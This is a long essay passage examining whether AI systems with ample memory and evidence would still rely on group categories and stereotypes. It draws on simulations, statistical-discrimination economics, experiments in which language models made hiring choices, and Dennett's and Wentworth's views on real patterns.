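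Stereotyping was highest when ρ was low and capacity was moderate. At very low capacity, the summary contained little about either the group or the individual. As capacity rose, the observer at first used it mostly for the group label, which takes fewer bits to store than the individual's choices. Identifying one of three equally common groups takes about 1.6 bits, while a tally of 15 choices among three fruits has 136 possible values and can take up to about 7 bits. As capacity rose further, the summary included more about the individual, and the stereotyping score fell.

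In the simulation, stereotyping rose as capacity fell, as the researchers had predicted, but only down to a point. Below that point stereotyping decreased, much as busier participants stereotyped less in the experiment by Nolan and colleagues. Giving more capacity to a very limited system could therefore make it stereotype more. Modern AI systems can keep a whole work history in memory, so for a task like hiring they are probably above the capacity at which stereotyping peaks.

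The score falls at high capacity, but the best prediction still uses the label, because 15 past choices aren't enough to determine what a person likes. The score is zero when the summary includes all of the label and all of the past choices, because both fractions are then 1.

For example, suppose one person picks apples 60 per cent of the time in the long run and another picks them 40 per cent of the time. The first has about a 21 per cent chance of picking apples exactly nine times in fifteen, and the second about a 6 per cent chance. Someone who picked apples nine times is therefore more likely to be the first kind of person but could well be the second. Their group is further evidence, and how much weight it deserves depends on how much else the observer knows. An observer with more memory and computing power would still have seen only fifteen choices.

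The simulation therefore supports only part of the abundance argument. With more capacity, an observer has less reason to use a label in place of individual evidence, but may still have reason to use both. The simulation also leaves out false beliefs about groups. A machine could learn such a belief from human text and store it perfectly, and more capacity alone would not correct it.

### Why unfamiliar groups look alike

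In a second simulation, Taylor-Davies and Quillien tested whether limited capacity could produce the human bias towards seeing outsiders as alike. They gave two groups opposite average tastes but the same amount of variation, and had the observer meet members of one group more often. They then estimated each person's tastes from the observer's summary and compared how varied the two groups appeared.

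With very little capacity, the observer stored almost no detail about either group. With slightly more, it stored details mainly about the group it met more often, because those details would be useful more often. The less familiar group then looked much more uniform than it was. This bias was largest when that group was rarest, and it shrank and levelled off as capacity increased. When the observer met both groups equally often, it showed no bias at any capacity.

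If limited capacity is why people see outsiders as alike, a machine with ample capacity should be less prone to the bias. But Taylor-Davies and Quillien also discuss an explanation by Konovalova and Le Mens that doesn't depend on capacity. People have met fewer members of other groups than of their own, and small samples tend to show less variation. A firm might have records of 4,000 employees under twenty-five and only five over seventy. A machine could remember every detail about those five people and still underestimate how much workers over seventy differ, unless it corrected for sample size.

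### How simple rules make group labels useful

In the fruit simulations, people's groups influenced their tastes. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) shows that simplifying can give a decision-maker a reason to use a group label even when the group makes no difference once the other relevant facts are known.

In their model, a firm or college ranks applicants and accepts them from the top down. Each applicant has a set of features, x, and belongs to either an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. A simple rule uses only some of the features and gives everyone who matches on them the same score, their average quality. Short decision trees and checklists work this way.

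The results depend on three assumptions. The first is that two applicants with the same features have the same quality, f(x), whatever their group. The second is that group A makes up more of the applicants at every step up in quality. If μ(x,A) and μ(x,D) are the shares of all applicants who have features x and belong to each group, then

whenever f(x) > f(x′), μ(x,A)/μ(x,D) > μ(x′,A)/μ(x′,D).

The third is a technical assumption that rules out coincidences in which different sets of applicants have exactly the same average quality.

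In an invented example, an applicant's attendance depends on two things: their attendance in previous jobs and whether they live on a direct bus route to the warehouse. Half of the applicants are under twenty-five.

| Past attendance | Direct bus | Expected attendance | Share of older applicants | Share of younger applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 98 per cent | 60 per cent | 30 per cent |
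| Poor | Yes | 90 per cent | 15 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Good | No | 86 per cent | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Poor | No | 78 per cent | 5 per cent | 20 per cent |

A system that has both facts gains nothing from using age, because expected attendance doesn't vary with age within a row. Now suppose the firm drops the question about buses from its application form. Among applicants with good past attendance, three-quarters of the older ones live on a direct route, so their expected attendance averages 95 per cent. Only half of the younger ones do, so theirs averages 92 per cent. Among applicants with poor past attendance, the averages are 87 and 84 per cent. Age is now a stand-in for the bus route, so a young applicant with a good record and a direct bus gets an estimate of 92 per cent instead of 98, and has no way to show that it is wrong.

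Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider rules that ignore group membership and lump together applicants of different quality. They prove that, under their assumptions, adding the group label to any such rule never lowers the average quality of the people accepted and sometimes raises it, depending on how many the firm accepts. Adding the label also never raises the share of accepted people who come from the disadvantaged group, and sometimes lowers it.

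They also prove that for any simple rule, some more complicated rule is at least as good on both quality and the share of disadvantaged applicants, however many people the firm hires, and better on both at some hiring levels. In the warehouse case, the firm could first hire the young applicants who have both good past attendance and a direct bus. Their expected attendance is 98 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent for everyone with good past attendance. But this rule uses age, and the first people it selects are all young. That is more equitable under the theorem's definition, but many people would dispute its assumption that a larger share for the disadvantaged group is always better.

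The second assumption requires more than a higher average quality in the advantaged group. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, applicants in group A have a slightly higher average quality than those in group D, 0.18 compared with 0.17. A rule uses one feature and ignores another. Among applicants who have the first feature, group D has the higher average, 0.83 compared with 0.72, and group D is also slightly ahead among those who lack it. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The firm still has a reason to use the group label, but using it helps the disadvantaged group.

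A group label is sometimes more useful than a fact that directly matters. Suppose an applicant is suitable if they have at least two of three qualifications. In the advantaged group, 90 per cent have each qualification, compared with 10 per cent in the disadvantaged group. The groups are equally large, the qualifications are independent within each group, and the firm will hire half of the applicants after checking one fact about each. About 91 per cent of its hires will be suitable if it checks a qualification, and about 97 per cent if it checks group membership. The label is more useful here because the groups are so different. If the figures were 60 and 40 per cent, about 76 per cent of hires would be suitable if the firm checked a qualification, and about 65 per cent if it checked group membership.

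Some evidence suggests that employers respond to missing information in this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in employer callbacks increased after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that some employers used race as a substitute for the information they had lost.

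These results partly support the abundance argument. If a firm simplifies because its computers can't handle more facts, better computers will remove that reason to use group labels. But firms also simplify for reasons that computing power does not change. They may never have collected the relevant facts, or a manager may want a rule short enough to understand. Programmers also choose simpler models when a detailed one would fit random variation in the data. A very capable hiring system could therefore use age only because it had to justify its decisions with a three-line rule.

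### Colour words invented by neural networks

A limit on communication can also keep categories coarse. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) tested this with pairs of neural networks that had never seen a human colour name. One network, the speaker, received one of the 330 colours from the World Color Survey and sent a single word to the other, the listener, which then had to pick the right colour out of two. The speaker had 1,024 words, so it could have used a different word for every colour.

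In the 60 games where the networks learned to communicate successfully, their vocabularies were simple and came close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, as human vocabularies do. The networks used simple vocabularies even though these were not good enough for a perfect score. In one version of the game, the most successful pair used a vocabulary with a complexity of 2.7 bits and chose correctly about 99 per cent of the time. A perfect score was possible, but the simplest vocabulary the researchers found that achieved it had a complexity of 3.75 bits.

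The researchers then varied how word-like the messages were during training. Some networks had to send one distinct word at a time, while others could send a blend of many words, which is closer to a continuous signal. More continuous messages led to more complex vocabularies, and the most continuous messages also led to clearly less efficient ones.

When messages had to be distinct words, larger speakers developed simpler vocabularies, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the abundance argument predicts. When messages were more continuous, the speaker's size made no significant difference. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that sending information in distinct words is hard, and that a more powerful speaker is better at being understood while sending less of it.

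The experiment tested which words the networks used, though, not how finely they could tell colours apart. A speaker could distinguish two shades of green and still use one word for both. So the results are better evidence about whether machines will speak with coarse categories than about whether they will rely on them.

Other research supports the main finding but shows that efficiency does not determine which categories emerge. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues had already found, in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020), that two artificial agents with a limited vocabulary develop nearly optimal colour categories. But according to *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), many highly efficient colour vocabularies look unlike human ones. In that study, neural networks moved towards human-like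 vocabularies more clearly when they both communicated with one another and passed their words on to new learners than when they did only one of these. A limit on communication may explain why machines would have colour categories, but it does not guarantee that those categories would match ours.

### A machine smaller than its world

The abundance argument depends on a machine having ample resources, but resources are ample only relative to a task. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that any real agent is part of the world it is trying to understand. The agent is therefore smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate model of every detail. A complete model would even have to include a model of the agent, as big as the agent itself. Such an agent needs what the paper calls high-level models, which describe the world in terms of things like tables and chairs.

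Coarse categories could remain necessary even as computers improve. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", according to which an agent is often orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They expect this to hold even if computing power grows exponentially, because the world agents deal with also becomes more complex. One reason is that more computing power lets machines sense the world in finer detail. For example, a warehouse that tracked every worker's movements to the nearest centimetre would have far more to summarise than one that only recorded who turned up.

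*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the objection. It treats the world as an endless computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which black and white cells on a grid change according to fixed rules. An agent is a pattern within a finite part of the grid. However large that part is, the agent's memory is finite, so there are always some ways of responding to the world it cannot carry out.

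They also define a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, and prove that an agent trying to maximise it is limited by its size and does worse if it stops learning. Few practical systems are designed to maximise this measure. A hiring system needs to estimate attendance, and the theorems do not show that it would run out of capacity doing so. The text of ten thousand applications of a hundred pages each takes up about three gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

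Applicants are much more complicated than their files. Whether someone turns up next March may depend on a sister's illness or a cancelled bus. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, argues that many processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. In his view, a mind with more capacity could use more concepts and model the world more precisely, but never completely. It would still have to ignore most details and look for regularities that allow shortcuts.

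The objection shows that even a very powerful machine would need summaries, but it gives much less reason to think the machine would need any particular category. A machine that can't track every event in an applicant's life could still summarise that life with thousands of details, and "under twenty-five" need not be one of them.

### The cost of a closer look

Even when a machine can afford a detailed analysis, it may have better uses for the computing power. A closer look is worth the cost when

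p × v > c,

where p is the probability that the closer look will change the decision, v is the average benefit when it does, and c is the cost of looking. Suppose it costs five cents to analyse a job application in full, and there is a 1 per cent chance that this will change the decision, with an average benefit of $500. The expected benefit is $5, so the system should analyse every application.

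For minor decisions, however, a detailed analysis can cost more than it gains. If a warehouse system is choosing a shelf for a parcel, the analysis might have a one in a thousand chance of changing the choice, for a benefit of ten cents. The expected benefit is a hundredth of a cent. If the analysis costs a tenth of a cent, the system does better to sort parcels into "heavy" and "light", even if its owner has plenty of money and computers. Cheaper computing makes detailed analysis worthwhile for more decisions, but as long as computing costs something, some decisions won't justify it.

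A machine can vary the level of detail it uses. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that mostly use less accurate models because their processing power is limited, and that have to decide when to switch to more accurate ones. A hiring system could likewise check every application quickly, then analyse only the promising or doubtful ones in full.

This saves computing power, but it can also keep a bad category in use. If the first check marks down applicants under twenty-five and the system never reads the files it rejects, it will miss the evidence that some of those applicants had excellent attendance. Its estimate of p for young applicants may be too low, and nothing in its records will correct it. The firm could test the estimate by having the system analyse a random sample of the rejected files in full. At five cents each, a thousand files would cost $50.

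## Why scarce evidence keeps group judgements useful

A machine can have all the computing power it could use and still have little evidence about a particular person. If an applicant has worked for only one month, the machine has only one month of attendance to assess, however fast it runs. The standard statistical formula for how much to rely on a group average in this situation does not include computing power.

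### How much weight the group deserves

Suppose the warehouse schedules everyone for twenty shifts a month. Let q be the number of those shifts an applicant would attend per month, averaged over the long run. The hiring system must estimate q, but the applicant's file covers only n months, with an average of y shifts attended per month.

Attendance in any one month varies around q, because of colds and missed buses, with variance σ². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Members of the applicant's group also differ from one another, so their values of q vary around the group's average, m, with variance τ². The system can mix the two averages:

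estimate = w × y + (1 − w) × m.

The estimate can be wrong because the months on file were unusual, which adds w² × σ²/n to the expected squared error. It can also be wrong because the applicant is unlike the rest of the group, which adds (1 − w)² × τ². Raising w increases the first amount and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = n/(n + σ²/τ²).

Suppose σ² is 4 and τ² is 1. A worker's attendance typically varies by about two shifts from month to month, and workers in the same group typically differ from the group's average by about one shift. The weight on the group average is then 4/(n + 4).

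| Months on file | Weight on the group average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 0.22 |
| 36 | 0.1 |
| 396 | 0.01 |

The applicant with two jobs over 14 months is in the third row. The last row represents 33 years of work, which nobody under 25 can have done.

The label has less effect than these weights may suggest. If younger staff average 17 shifts and older staff 18, changing "under twenty-five" to "over forty" should raise the estimate by 0.8 shifts for someone with one month of records and by 0.22 shifts for someone with fourteen. If the two groups have the same average and vary equally, changing the label should not change the estimate.

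This gives the label-swapping test a standard. If a system's estimate rises by 0.6 shifts for an applicant with fourteen months on file, it relies too much on age. If the estimate doesn't rise, the system gives up a little accuracy.

A system could also apply the formula correctly to wrong inputs. If it has learned from human text that young staff average 15 shifts when they really average 17, its estimate for the same applicant will be 0.44 shifts too low. If it underestimates how much young staff differ and uses 0.25 for τ² instead of 1, it will give the group average a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.22.

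More computing power can help a little. A system that reads every note in a file might learn that the three missed shifts followed an operation, and so treat them as a poor guide to next year. It might also estimate m, σ² and τ² more accurately from the firm's records. But once it has used everything relevant in the file, further processing adds nothing. Similarly, extra capacity could not give the observer in the fruit simulations a sixteenth choice.

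### Phelps's employers

Economists arrived at the same formula while trying to explain why employers might treat equally able workers differently. In 1972 Edmund Phelps published a short model of an employer who sees a job applicant's test score and also knows the average skill of the applicant's group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's best prediction as a weighted average of the score and the group's mean. The weight on the score is the test's reliability:

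variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of the test's error).

This is w with a single observation. The employer in the model wants only to predict skill and feels no hostility towards anyone.

*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes two ways the model leads to different treatment for people with the same score. Either the groups differ in average skill, or they have the same average but the test is noisier for one of them.

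Suppose both groups average 50 points, and the test's reliability is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. An applicant who scores 70 gets a prediction of 66 in group A but 60 in group B. For a score of 30, the predictions are 34 and 40. The test's lower reliability for group B hurts that group's good applicants and helps its weak ones.

Aigner and Cain argue that this can't on its own explain why a group earns less overall, because the gains and losses cancel out. They show that it can if employers also dislike risk, since they will then pay less for workers whose skill is harder to predict. Fang and Moro describe another explanation, from a model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch, in which many people compete for few jobs. If the firm above hires only people with predictions over 62, applicants from group A need more than 65 points and applicants from group B need more than 74.

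An AI hiring system could easily make noisier assessments of some groups than of others. For instance, it might misread references from a country whose job titles it rarely saw in training. A more capable system could reduce this noise significantly, because the noise comes from how the system reads the evidence, not from the applicant.

### Finer groups

A capable machine would still be judging people by group even if, as a defender of the abundance argument can reply, its groups were much finer than age, race or sex. Aigner and Cain make a similar point about tests when they ask whether a test score is a person's own characteristic or also refers to the group of people with that score.

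Narrower groups can increase the right weight on the group average. People in a narrow group tend to be more alike, so τ² is smaller. If τ² falls from 1 to 0.25, the right weight for someone with fourteen months on file rises from 0.22 to 0.53. A weight of 0.53 would be too high for a group as varied as everyone under twenty-five.

A category that is too broad lumps together cases that differ too much, while one that is too narrow has too few members for its average to be reliable. Jehiel and Mohlin (2025) describe this in *Categorization in Games* as a trade-off between bias and variance.

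To see how this works, suppose a firm predicts attendance from commuting time alone. Its past staff are spread evenly between no commute and an hour. Expected attendance falls steadily as the commute gets longer, and varies across the staff with a variance of 1. Individuals vary around the expected value for their commute with a variance of 4. The firm divides the hour into k equal bands and predicts the average of the applicant's band. With N past staff, the bands add roughly

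1/k² + 4k/N

to the squared error. The first part comes from treating everyone in a band alike, and the second from having only N/k people in each band.

| Number of bands | Added error with 2,000 past staff | Added error with 2,000,000 past staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.002 |

The best number of bands is the cube root of N/2, which is 10 for the smaller firm and only 100 for the larger one, even though the larger firm has a thousand times as many records. With 2,000 records, using a thousand bands is worse than ignoring commutes. The problem gets harder with more facts, because ten bands for each of six facts make a million combinations.

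Mohlin (2014) proves more general results of this kind in *Optimal categorization*. The best categories for prediction get smaller as the database grows, and where the average outcome changes quickly from one kind of case to the next. They get larger where outcomes are noisy or cases are rare.

The result about rare cases matters for minorities. Fryer and Jackson (2003), in *Categorical Cognition*, likewise find that the best categorisation lumps less frequent types of experience together. A hiring system with thousands of records of young staff and only five of staff over seventy might do best to divide the young into fifty groups and leave the old in one. It would then judge older applicants more crudely because it had so few records of them, even if it had plenty of memory and no false beliefs about them.

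In the commuting example, the firm could generalise without categories by fitting a straight line to its data. This could work better than using categories, because it requires estimating only two numbers. But the firm would have to assume that attendance changes with distance at a roughly constant rate, which two thousand records can't fully establish.

### Too many possible concepts

Any learner needs some assumption of this kind, as the tennis example showed for 24 kinds of day. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* also gives the count for forty yes-or-no facts. A concept, in the sense that machine learning researchers use, is a rule that puts some kinds of case in and leaves the others out. Each of the 2⁴⁰ possible kinds of applicant can be in or out, so the number of possible concepts is

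2^(2^40).

Written out, this number would have about 331 billion digits.

If each new example rules out half of the concepts that still fit, a learner needs about 2⁴⁰ examples to get down to one. By then it has seen every possible kind of applicant and has nothing left to predict. Yudkowsky points out that neither a human mind nor a computer the size of the observable universe could consider all these concepts. Even a machine that could would be unable to make predictions about a new kind of applicant, because the concepts that fitted its examples would split evenly on it, as they did on new kinds of day.

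Yudkowsky concludes that learning "is nearly all inductive bias". A learner rules out almost every concept before it sees any evidence and keeps only very regular ones.

The count shows only that a learner must favour some concepts over others, not that those concepts must be simple. Yudkowsky prefers simple ones because a complicated enough boundary can fit any set of past cases by listing them one by one. The rule "Reliable people are Tamsin and Joe" might fit a firm's records perfectly, but it wouldn't help the firm judge the next applicant.

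A preference for simple concepts does not guarantee that a system will use any particular human label. "Under twenty-five" is simple for a system whose records include dates of birth, but so is "commutes for over forty minutes". Simplicity also depends on the facts a system starts with. A system that received only workers' card-swipe times would need a complicated rule to identify the young ones, and might never form the category.

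### Stereotypes about invented groups

The weighting formula treats the group's average as known. In practice, a decision-maker has to learn the average from experience, and its own choices affect what experience it gets.

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths show how this can produce a false stereotype. In each of forty rounds, an agent picks a member of one of four groups. It wants as much help as possible, but doesn't know that members of every group help 90 per cent of the time.

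The agent uses a standard method called Thompson sampling. For each group, it keeps a range of success rates that are plausible given its experience so far. In each round, it draws one rate at random from each range and picks the group with the highest draw.

At the start, the agent expects every group to help half the time. Suppose it happens to pick the red group and gets help. It now expects red to help 67 per cent of the time, and after a second success 75 per cent, while its expectation for the other groups stays at 50. It therefore tends to pick red again, and because red usually helps, it has little reason to try another group. After nine successes in ten tries, it expects help from red 83 per cent of the time and from any untried group 50 per cent of the time, even though the groups are identical.

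In fifty simulated games, agents of this kind tended to settle on one of the four groups and rate it above the rest. Agents that picked groups at random estimated all four more accurately. In two online experiments with 2,404 people in total, participants who played a similar game about an imaginary place called Toma City also formed false impressions of differences between groups.

The agent in the simulation has no prejudice and has enough memory. The researchers calculated the best possible strategy for a game of this length, and its results were consistent with those of Thompson sampling, so a cleverer agent would not avoid this behaviour. An agent whose only goal is to be helped loses nothing by sticking with red, but people in the other groups lose out.

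An expectation of 50 per cent for an untried group reflects a lack of knowledge rather than a stereotype, as long as the agent remembers how little it knows. But a manager who sees only the two estimates, 83 and 50 per cent, could naturally read them as a finding that the groups differ.

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025, revised July 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave language models a version of this game. Each model played a hiring consultant in Toma City, whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of forty rounds, the model saw a job opening and chose among four applicants, one from each village. It then learned whether that applicant had been a good fit, and earned a point if so. The jobs ranged from lawyer and doctor to childcare aide and dishwasher. An applicant's village had no effect on their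 chance of success.

The models sorted the villages into different kinds of work more than human players did, and newer and larger models did so more than older and smaller ones. To check whether the models were drawing on associations from their training, the researchers ran hundreds of games with only one job opening each. The models showed no consistent link between villages and jobs in these first choices, so the bias came from playing the game.

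The more capable models stereotyped more, which is a problem for the abundance argument. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. If a Tufa has done well as a banker, a capable model is more likely to notice and to pick a Tufa for the next similar job. The same models do better than older ones on standard tests of bias, which ask separate questions and give no feedback.

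The result has limits. The researchers told the models to earn as many points as possible, and a model could do that while hiring every banker from one village. The models also had no information about each candidate except their village. The newest models tested were from 2025.

The researchers tried several ways to reduce the sorting. When applicants had only a 10 per cent chance of success in every job, GPT-4o assigned people almost at random, presumably because frequent failures gave it a reason to try other groups. But the sorting returned when the researchers used more realistic success rates, which differed from job to job. Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, reduced the sorting only sometimes.

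Paying the models to explore worked best. The researchers added a bonus for each hire, equal to

1/(1 + number of earlier hires from the same village for that kind of job).

The first Tufa hired for a kind of job earned one extra point, the second earned half a point, and the third earned a third of a point. With this bonus, almost all the models spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would have. Gemini was the exception and stayed biased.

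The bonus makes hiring worse when groups really do differ. In another version of the game, each village was secretly suited to one kind of job, and the bonus led the models to make fewer good hires. A firm that doesn't know in advance whether its groups differ could reward exploration at first and reduce the bonus as it learns more.

Aigner and Cain argued that false beliefs about groups should not last in a competitive market, because an employer who wrongly thinks one group more productive will overpay its members and lose out to better-informed rivals. But in Toma City, rivals could discover that the belief was false only by hiring from the neglected villages. If every firm used the same hiring model, and it led them all to hire from the same villages, there might be no better-informed rival.

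### Giving models more evidence about the person

If a system relies on groups because it lacks other evidence, it should rely on them less when it gets some. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues had models assign refugees to Canadian cities, and varied how much the models knew about each refugee. When the models knew only ethnicity, they again sorted people by group. Adding each person's age and education reduced the sorting by 0.70 on the researchers' index, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and the shape of a tattoo. Some models still sorted by ethnicity when given the more relevant facts. A model that stops crediting success to ethnicity may also start crediting it to age.

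*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) ran larger tests with simulations of real people. It gave a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background, then asked the model to answer new questions as that person would. It compared these "digital twins" with the real people in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as whether someone would share a particular news article.

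| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Those facts and the rest of the 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Adding hundreds of a person's answers to fourteen facts such as age, race and political party barely improved accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. The added answers did make the twins somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom. Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins may mostly rely on demographic stereotypes.

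*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also gave them surveys. The current version of the paper, revised in November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model predicted 60.4 per cent of answers correctly with demographic facts alone, 69.4 per cent with the interview, and 72.8 per cent with the interview and surveys together. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

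The researchers also tested for stereotyping directly, by checking whether a simulation agreed more with the real person or with a prediction from the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations that used a short self-description agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points, while those that used interviews and surveys agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points.

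As in the formula, the first pieces of evidence helped most. When the researchers removed a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so a fifth of the interview gave about three-quarters of the benefit.

The two studies used different models and measures, but their results likely differ because the evidence in Park and colleagues' study bore more closely on the questions. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues asked about many unfamiliar situations. Park and colleagues found a similar limit when they had their simulations play economic games for money. Giving Claude the interviews and surveys did not improve its predictions in these games, and whatever information it had about a person, it did no better than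 guessing the average choice for everyone. A two-hour interview can provide plenty of evidence about someone's politics and almost none about how they split money with a stranger.

So a model isn't always making a mistake when it relies on what it knows about a person's group. To show a mistake, one needs to know how much better the model could have done with the same evidence. Park and colleagues provide a partial answer by training a smaller open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers. It got 75.2 per cent of the survey questions right, so the larger model, which had no such training, had left some of the evidence unused.

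### Whether an accurate estimate can wrong someone

A hiring system with the right averages and weights can still give a young applicant a lower estimate than an older one with the same record, because of what other young people did. Many people think this wrongs the applicant even if the estimate is the best available. Aigner and Cain quote the economists Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius, who call it discrimination to treat each member of a group as having the group's average traits, even when employers are right about the average. Lester Thurow, another economist, also objected to judging people by their group's average instead of their own characteristics.

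Aigner and Cain reply that this objection is too broad. If a test score also places a person in a group, an employer who uses tests is judging people by their group too. They ask whether an employer can avoid discrimination only by knowing every relevant fact about a person. No employer knows that much, so by that standard all hiring would be discrimination.

The reply works against a ban on all group evidence, but someone can object to using age or race without objecting to test scores. An attendance record reflects what the applicant did and could have done differently, while nobody chooses their year of birth. Also, someone underrated by one firm's test may do better on another's, but a reliable young worker gets the same deduction from every employer who uses age.

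An employer's estimate of a group's average skill can also be accurate partly because of how employers treat the group. Fang and Moro contrast Phelps's model with one that Kenneth Arrow published in 1973, in which the groups start out the same. If employers expect few skilled workers in a group, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train and the expectation comes true. In a related model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, workers invest in their skills in proportion to w, the weight that employers put on individual evidence. If w is 0.5 for one group and 0.8 for another, the first group invests five-eighths as much as the second. A machine that learned from the resulting records would find a real difference between the groups, and would help sustain it by using it.

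According to Quartz, the economist William Spriggs regards the theory of statistical discrimination as one way racism has entered economics, because it traces bigoted beliefs to observed differences between groups. The theory does not imply that such beliefs are always accurate or fair. But the Toma City experiments partly support his suspicion, because they show that people and models can perceive a difference between groups that doesn't exist.

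The accuracy a firm would lose by ignoring age also matters. Suppose again that younger staff average 17 shifts and older staff 18, half of the applicants are young, σ² is 4, and τ² is 1. Without age, the system has to use the overall average of 17.5 for everyone.

| Months on file | Expected squared error using age | Expected squared error ignoring age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
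| 14 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 36 | 0.100 | 0.102 |

For the applicant with fourteen months on file, ignoring age raises the error by less than 5 per cent. A firm that thinks it unfair to use age could easily accept that. The increase is 25 per cent for applicants with no record, and many young applicants have none. But if the firm ignores age and offers each applicant without a record a trial month, its expected error is 0.95, which is lower than the 1.00 it would get by using age without a trial.

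## Does the world itself favour the categories people use?

A machine could arrive at human categories without copying them from people, even if it had ample memory and evidence. Some categories may mark real structure in the world, and any capable observer might find that structure, much as two surveyors working separately would map the same river. The machine would then share these categories with people because both had found the same structure, though people found it first. Extra memory would not remove the structure, so this possibility is a problem for the abundance argument.

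### Nozick's Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an opposing case, in which observers are so intelligent that they seem to have no use for human categories. Daniel Dennett describes and answers it in *True Believers* (1981), an essay on what it takes to have beliefs.

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to calculate from its physics. The second is to rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really has beliefs.

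Nozick's Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do by tracking particles. They don't need the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. They see no brokers or bids on Wall Street, but they can predict days in advance the ink marks that will record the closing value of the Dow Jones index. If they can predict us perfectly without the category of belief, perhaps that category is only an aid for observers with limited minds.

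Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the telephone and vibrations of his vocal cords. But the broker could have dialled differently or used other words, or another broker could have made the call, with the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see that all these movements count as the same order miss a pattern in the world.

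"An order for 500 shares" is an unusually good category because replacing one such order with another makes almost no difference to what the market does next. In information bottleneck terms, merging these orders loses almost no information about the market. Few human categories are nearly as good. Replacing one worker under twenty-five with another, for example, may change a warehouse's attendance figures a lot.

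Dennett also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. They hear her ask the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, then tell him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a huge number of physical events, such as a car slowing down at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a collision. To a Martian without the concepts of belief and desire, the human's success would look like magic.

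Dennett then points out that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against a human is already treating that human as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. Disguising the human as a Martian would avoid this, but the Martian would still be treating its opponent as an agent. Dennett concludes that the Martians might fail to see people as having beliefs, but that they can't lack the concept of belief, because beings who observe, theorise and communicate have to apply it to themselves.

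This shows that the categories are available, but not that the Martians would use them on us. Their predictions are already perfect. They could calculate, case by case, that a thousand different finger movements would lead to the same trade, and still have no reason to group those movements under one label.

The same thing can also contain more than one real pattern. Dennett allows that two different interpretations of a person may be equally good, and that different cultures might attribute different beliefs to the same person because they have different interests. The world could therefore contain many more real patterns than people have noticed, and human categories could be just one selection from them.

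A machine inside the world is too small to track every particle in it, so no actual machine could be like Nozick's Martians. Like the human who overhears the telephone call, a real machine would have to rely on patterns of some kind.

### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that such machines would mostly find the same patterns as people, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a short summary of part of the world that keeps what matters for prediction.

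1. Most details of a system make no difference far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its distant effects.
2. These summaries are roughly the concepts that people already use.
3. Many different kinds of mind will arrive at the same summaries.
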